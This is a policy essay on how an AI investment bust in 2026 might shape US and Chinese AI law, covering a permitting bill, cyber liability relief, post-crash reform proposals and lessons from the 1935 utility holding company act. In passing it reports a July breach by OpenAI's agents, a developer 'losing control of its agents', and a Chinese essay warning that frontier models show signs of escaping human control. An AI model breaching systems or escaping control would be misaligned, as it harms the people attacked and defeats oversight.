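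In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), two campaigners against an AI rescue, argue that the law is a covert bailout in Block's sense. They concede that it does not promise taxpayers' money to AI companies, but say it will protect AI developers from market discipline by giving them the energy policies they want before the new Democratic majority takes office.

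Electricity is the biggest obstacle to opening new AI data centers, so a law that speeds up power projects is "very much a data center bill" (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Some supporters said the law would not help data centers at all, but Heatmap News found this to be untrue.

But the law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). One of its sponsors, Senator Martin Heinrich, expects them to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules. Another sponsor, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, called the law a "whack against an industry run amok" in a statement quoted in *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape,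 including data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

An extra $35 billion over a decade is $3.5 billion a year, less than half a percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to invest in 2026. Companies waiting for power would probably pay that to open their data centers sooner, so the industry seems likely to gain overall. But regulators still have to work out what each data center owes.

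The word "bailout" fits less well, because the industry was not in distress when two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill in September. AI investment was then at a record high, and versions of permitting reform had been stalled in Congress for decades. Critics were already linking the bill to an AI bubble on October 13, more than three weeks before the crash, in *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026). Supporters also wanted the bill to help wind and solar farms, which depend on new power lines. *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill* (Lowman, 2026) defends the bill as a climate law.

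The election explains the rush to pass the bill better than the crash does. Most House Democrats voted against it, and Blum reports that any version was thought less likely to pass once they took control in January. Supporters had to finish before then, regardless of share prices.

The law could still help developers survive a later bust by giving them cheaper and faster access to power, which would be help given in advance, like the subsidies AI Now objects to. Its effect on frontier AI governance is indirect. Nothing in these accounts of the law concerns tests, audits or incident reports for AI models, but the law could bring more computing power into use sooner, which would leave regulators less time to prepare.

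Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also criticize a less noticed move by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which signaled in August that it would exempt some data center bonds from rules on securitization, the practice of packaging loans and selling them to investors. The exemption would make it easier for risky AI debt to spread through the financial system. It was not a response to the autumn's losses, but it could help turn a future bust in the AI sector into an economy-wide crisis.

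### Cyber liability

On November 12, a week after the crash, Trump's AI task force recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months. A month earlier, it had warned developers to report and fix such incidents or face unspecified consequences. An official told Eastland that the earlier approach might discourage companies from sharing information.

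Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the measure as part of a rush to protect AI companies while investors were pulling out. They describe it as a new rule that shields developers from damages when their models hack someone. But it was a recommendation about action by regulators, and the published accounts mention no change to victims' right to sue.

It is less clear who would benefit. Eastland describes an incentive for AI developers, while a summary of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks and voluntarily report them in good faith (Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026).

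If the relief covers only victims, Hugging Face could report the July breach by OpenAI's agents without worrying that a regulator would punish it for weak security. If the relief also covers developers, OpenAI could be protected from punishment for losing control of its agents.

Protecting people who report mistakes honestly can improve safety. American aviation regulators have long waived penalties for many pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes, because the regulators learn more from the reports than from the fines. This protection works best when it excludes reckless conduct and someone independent reads the reports. Limiting liability for a year without either condition would be closer to ordinary deregulation.

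The change came so soon after the crash that the two may be connected, but no direct evidence links them. The task force was set up because of the breaches, and the reason it gave fits its job. State laws on incident reporting are unaffected.

### Trump's warning against "stifling" AI

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments must manage carefully. He then rejected strict regulation, though published versions of his wording differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation." Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence.

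Opposition to "robust" rules would cover a bill like Trahan's, while opposition to "globalist" rules might cover only international agreements. The difference may not help Trahan much, because in both versions he went on to reject anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. He announced no new order or bill.

Trump had said much the same before the crash, which at most gave him another argument for his position. In mid-September he answered calls for regulation by saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On September 29, the day he announced the voluntary accord, he promised never to stifle AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,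 2026).

### China's announcement

China's economic planning agency announced on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Chinese AI shares had fallen sharply by then, but the timing alone does not show that the fall led to the announcement.

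The timing is the only evidence that the sell-offs prompted the government's announcement, which was about AI safety. If the government had been responding mainly to investors' losses, one might expect rules on selling or trading shares, like those described in Banner's history.

Chinese officials had other reasons to act. That same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control. At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping still called AI an engine of economic growth and urged neighboring countries to use more of it. A government that wants AI used throughout its economy has good reason to write safety standards, regardless of technology share prices.

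## Would rules written after a bust cover the dangers of frontier AI?

Rules written after a bust would probably leave out the dangers of frontier AI unless someone had already drafted that part of the law. In a bust, people would see lost savings, lost jobs, half-built data centers and perhaps fraud trials. Frontier AI governance deals with people who use models to build weapons or attack computer systems, and with models that escape human control. A fall in investment would do little to make these dangers visible.

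The problems a bust creates and the dangers of frontier AI overlap in one case. If someone stole a bankrupt developer's models, or a creditor sold them carelessly, the bust would have helped cause the danger, so lawmakers dealing with failed companies would have a reason to discuss it.

### Ramzanali's eight proposals

Ramzanali's plan for the aftermath of a crash is the most detailed, so it gives a fair idea of what Congress might consider. The plan deals only with financial damage, so the last column of this table judges it by a standard Ramzanali did not try to meet.

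| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop risky financing | Ban circular equity deals if they helped cause the crash; make companies disclose data center debt; end state and local subsidies | Indirect: less money for training and construction |
| Prosecute fraud | Seek prison sentences under existing laws | None |
| Build a public cloud | Buy failed companies' data centers for public use | Indirect, and could go either way |
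| Sustain AI research | Pay for work in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting | None, unless safety research gets a share |
| Protect workers | Expand unemployment insurance; hire laid-off technology workers for government; limit surveillance at work | Slight and indirect: agencies could gain people who understand AI |
| Separate AI developers from data centers | Stop companies that make AI from owning data centers or chip businesses | Indirect: some developers would pay more for computing power |
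| Regulate digital utilities | Make cloud companies check who their customers are; require equal treatment of customers; create a digital regulator | Direct for the customer checks, otherwise indirect |
| Ban surveillance-based business | Prohibit ads, prices and wages based on personal data | Indirect: less advertising money to spend on AI |

Only the customer checks would reduce a frontier risk directly. A cloud company would have to verify who was renting its chips, much as a bank verifies who is opening an account, and might notice a criminal group renting thousands of them. But if developers had to serve all customers on equal terms, as the same proposal would require, they might find it harder to turn away someone who kept asking how to make a virus more dangerous. Lawmakers could address this by writing an exception for refusals on safety grounds.

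The advertising ban might reduce spending on frontier AI more than the financial rules would. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from ads and use some of it to build AI. They could still match ads to the page a person is reading, so they would keep some of that revenue. The ban on circular financing might have less effect than it seems. Ramzanali expects chip and cloud companies to instead pay the money to their shareholders, many of whom might put it back into AI.

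### Separating developers from data centers

Ramzanali takes this idea from the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking and forced J.P. Morgan to split in two. Google would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses, and Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, Azure. Amazon's cloud business would become a separate company and give up its shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers could still rent as much computing power as they could afford.

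The aim is to stop cloud companies from subsidizing AI. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of a developer and gives it a $1 billion discount. If the discount makes the developer worth $1 billion more, the cloud company gains $200 million on its stake, so the discount costs it $800 million instead of the full $1 billion. Google owns all of its AI division, so a discount to that division costs it nothing.

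Separation would therefore affect Google the most. It would affect Anthropic much less, because Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. In a later bust, Google's AI researchers would have less money to fall back on, so their work might slow down more. But independent cloud companies would want as many customers as possible, which could help new developers start competing.

Separation might also make large training runs easier to monitor. A data center company that owned no part of a developer would have one less reason to keep quiet about a dangerous project. It could still lose a customer by speaking up, so the law would have to require it to report such projects.

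### Could a public cloud speed up frontier AI?

Ramzanali wants the public cloud to build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing time. National laboratories and state computing centers could buy data centers cheaply from bankrupt owners, as long as they did not bid up the price. Ramzanali does not discuss whether this would speed up frontier model development.

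One project could train a frontier model in a single large data center if it got enough of the chips. In training, an Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, and 10,000 would take nearly ten months.

Ordinary academic projects would use far less, but they could still help frontier developers. Researchers test new methods in small experiments and usually publish the results, which any company can then use. A public cloud would keep these experiments going through a bust, which would undo part of the slowdown Remmelt hopes for.

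The effect also depends on who would buy the chips otherwise. If the government didn't bid at the auction, a surviving frontier developer might buy them to build its next model. Public ownership would at least let officials decide how the chips were used. They could cap the computing power for any one project well below the frontier and reserve time for safety tests. A public cloud would probably make frontier AI safer on balance if it had those limits. Otherwise, it might mostly replace the research money lost in the bust.

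### A digital regulator

Ramzanali argues that no federal agency has the powers or resources to enforce rules like these, and wants a new one to handle privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets. It would have no safety duties at first, but Congress could add them later. Congress did something similar in the 1930s, when it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police share trading and a year later put it in charge of reorganizing the electricity industry.

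An agency of economists and privacy lawyers could not judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon, so it would need different staff before taking that on. It would also be vulnerable to a hostile president, as the consumer bureau has been.

### Would Remmelt's indirect restrictions work?

The four kinds of rules that Remmelt hopes a coalition could agree on would affect frontier developers very differently.

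**Limits on computing power** would restrict a frontier developer most directly, if they applied to training. Environmentalists are more likely to ask for limits on a data center's use of electricity and water. A developer could get around those limits by training for longer or spreading the work over several sites.

A limit on the computation used in training would also weaken with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in three years would be as capable as one trained today with 27 times as many. Regulators would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year to keep its effect the same. After a bust, Congress might find it easy to set a limit above what anyone could then afford, because no company would lose anything right away. Opposition would come when investors returned and companies could afford to exceed the limit.

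**Data rules** would raise costs without stopping a rich developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, about 9% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Developers can also buy licenses, generate their own text, or train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A strict ban on collecting data from websites would hurt more, since better data accounted for much of the progress in Patel and Han's experiments. But it would probably hurt startups more than the leading developers, which already have large collections of data.

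**Worker protections** would do the least to reduce the dangers of frontier AI. Better pay for people who label data, for example, would hardly affect what a model can do. Whistleblower protection is the exception, because employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a failed safety test.

**Product liability** would give developers a reason to prevent harm, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer is worth only $100 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If a bust reduces its value to $20 billion, its expected loss falls to $200 million. Liability would therefore work worst just after a bust, unless the law also made developers buy insurance.

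Remmelt's indirect route could thus restrain frontier AI, but mostly through a limit on training. People angry about lost savings would have less reason to demand that limit than anything else on his list.

### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

The best historical evidence for Remmelt and Ramzanali comes from the electricity industry, which Congress broke up after the crash of 1929. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) describes how Samuel Insull, who built Chicago's power system, came to control power companies in much of the country with very little money of his own.

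He used layers of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Suppose a power company is worth $100 million, and half of that money comes from bonds and nonvoting shares. An investor can then control it by buying half of the voting shares for $25 million. If a holding company with the same mix of funding buys those shares, its owner needs only $6.25 million, and another layer reduces this to about $1.6 million. Losses also multiply with each layer. If the power company's value falls by 10%, the top company's voting shares lose 80% of their value.

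When Insull's companies collapsed in 1931 and 1932, they had 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, many of them customers or employees. Almost all the losses came from the holding companies and investment trusts, while the power companies they owned fared much better. Across the industry, 53 utility holding companies went into bankruptcy or receivership after the crash, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

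By then the government had been investigating for years. In 1926 Insull had given $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. Senators who favored public power used the scandal to push for an inquiry, and in February 1928, 20 months before the crash, the Senate told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the industry. The inquiry took seven years, and its reports filled 84 volumes. U.S. Congress' *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1935) cites those reports as the basis for its findings.

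The companies spent millions of dollars fighting the bill, and in the summer of 1935 it seemed close to defeat. Then a Senate committee under Hugo Black found that a utility executive had paid for a thousand fake telegrams to a congressman in the names of people in a small Pennsylvania town. The scandal saved the bill, as WorldCom's would later save the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in August, almost six years after the crash.

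Section 11 of the Act, which opponents called the "death sentence," required the SEC to limit each holding company to a single connected power system and remove unnecessary corporate layers. The companies had to sell thousands of local gas and electricity businesses. Holding companies that remained under SEC supervision needed its approval before issuing shares or buying another utility. This resembled the premarket approval that Remmelt wants for AI models, although the SEC was judging business deals.

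Enforcement took much longer than passage. More than 100 companies sued, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the Act's registration requirements until 1938. The SEC had largely finished the reorganization by 1952, according to its 1995 staff report, *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies*. Congress added exemptions in 1978 and 1992 and repealed the Act in 2005, 70 years after passing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

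### How AI differs from electricity

The Act shows that Congress can reorganize a powerful industry after a crash. It also supports Remmelt's view that an industry can lose its political standing because of a bust. Insull's investors had been his most loyal supporters, and he lost them almost overnight.

But the Act dealt with the arrangement that had ruined those investors. Congress could show how the layers of holding companies had lost people their money, and then abolish the layers. The same reasoning would support a ban on circular financing, or the separation of developers from data centers. It would not lead Congress to require tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, because the lack of such tests would not have caused anyone to lose their savings.

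Congress also had far more evidence about electricity than it has about frontier AI. When Insull's companies failed, the FTC had been investigating the industry for about four years. Nothing on that scale exists for AI, though California's incident reports are a start. A congressional committee could start a long inquiry now without the president's signature. If a bust came in 2029, the committee would by then have published a record of what had gone wrong inside the companies.

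Another problem is that AI changes faster than the power industry did. The SEC could spend 17 years on the reorganization because a power company did much the same job in 1952 as in 1935. A frontier law that took even five years to enforce might apply to models that nobody used anymore.

Within months of a bust, Congress could probably require AI developers to disclose more, but stronger rules would need much more preparation. The Securities Act of 1933 passed the House after five hours of debate, but it let companies go ahead once they had told investors about the risks. The New Deal law that changed the industry's structure took two more years and needed the FTC's evidence.

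### What advocates would need ready

Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for an AI crisis. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A full draft had existed for years before there was enough political support to adopt it.

In this approach, the drafters settle the main duties and how to enforce them, but write the rest in separate parts that lawmakers can combine to suit the crisis. They also rely on existing laws and institutions where possible, because crises more often activate these than create new ones. For American AI policy, these would include the state laws on incident reports and audits, which a federal bill could copy.

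Chatham House focuses mostly on crises in which AI itself does harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It suggests defining in advance what would trigger emergency powers, and having courts check how officials use them. A market crash would not set off any of the triggers it describes. Advocates preparing for a bust would need different ones, such as a frontier developer filing for bankruptcy or dismissing most of its security staff.

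They would also need proposals that belong in a law about failed companies and lost savings. A short chapter on frontier AI might contain these four rules:

- A court can sell a bankrupt developer's models only to a buyer that meets security standards, and someone must guard them until the sale.
- Developers that sell shares or bonds must tell investors about serious safety incidents, since one could destroy the company's value.
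- Cloud companies must identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- Any developer that receives public money must accept independent audits, even after it repays the money.

Each has an obvious connection to the bust, so a legislator could defend it to voters who doubt that AI is dangerous. The chapter would still leave gaps. For example, a healthy private company that took no public money could avoid the audits. Advocates could seek broader duties through the bills that Democrats are preparing for 2027, if those have not passed by then.

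Committee staff would also need to see the draft before the crisis, as gabsherm advises. Outside groups start at a disadvantage, since the laws gabsherm cites, including the Patriot Act, all grew out of proposals from people inside or close to government. They also compete with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, by gabsherm's count. gabsherm calls the advice a hypothesis and supports it only with examples of proposals that succeeded, such as the consumer bureau.

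Chatham House would also give government AI safety institutes, which test models, more authority in a crisis, particularly when people distrust technology companies. That would be useful after a bust, when lawmakers might dismiss anything developers said about their own models. An institute can't gain lawmakers' trust in a week, so it would need staff and access to models before the crisis.

### Avoiding a bad safety law

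Romano's complaint that Congress legislates carelessly in a crisis applies especially to AI safety. A badly chosen test could lead people to believe that a dangerous model was safe. If every test result had to be published, attackers could learn what a model can do. And a threshold that made sense in one year could miss the most dangerous models two years later.

Romano's remedy, an expiry date, would let frontier developers end the rules by blocking a single renewal vote, perhaps five years after the bust, when they had money again and the public had lost interest. Cudahy and Henderson expect governments to neglect crash-era laws in the next boom, because no politician wants to be blamed for ending the boom.

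A safer version would require a review by a fixed date but keep the rules in force until Congress replaced them. An independent body could report on which rules had worked, and Congress could commit to voting on its recommendations. The utility law would have benefited from such a review. In the early 1980s the SEC concluded that the law had served its purpose and asked Congress to repeal it, but Congress took more than 20 years to do so.

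Delegating the technical details to an agency would help. Congress could require developers to test for certain dangers and let the agency choose the tests, so that they could change as models did. But the agency might never decide, as happened with the Dodd-Frank rules on bankers' pay. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a temporary standard into the law. For instance, Illinois's audit standards could apply nationwide if the agency had not set its own within a year.

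The utility law also contains a useful way to set a threshold. In 1935 the U.S. Congress presumed that any company with 10% of a utility's voting shares was a holding company, but let the SEC exempt companies that had no real control and include companies below 10% that had a controlling influence. A frontier AI law could do the same with computing power, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations by default but letting the agency exempt harmless models and add smaller ones that did badly in safety tests.

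A frontier AI law should differ from the Act in one detail and keep a developer's duties in force while the agency considers its request for an exemption. A company that applied for an exemption in good faith was free of the Act's duties until the SEC ruled. An AI developer with the same right could release its model the day after applying.
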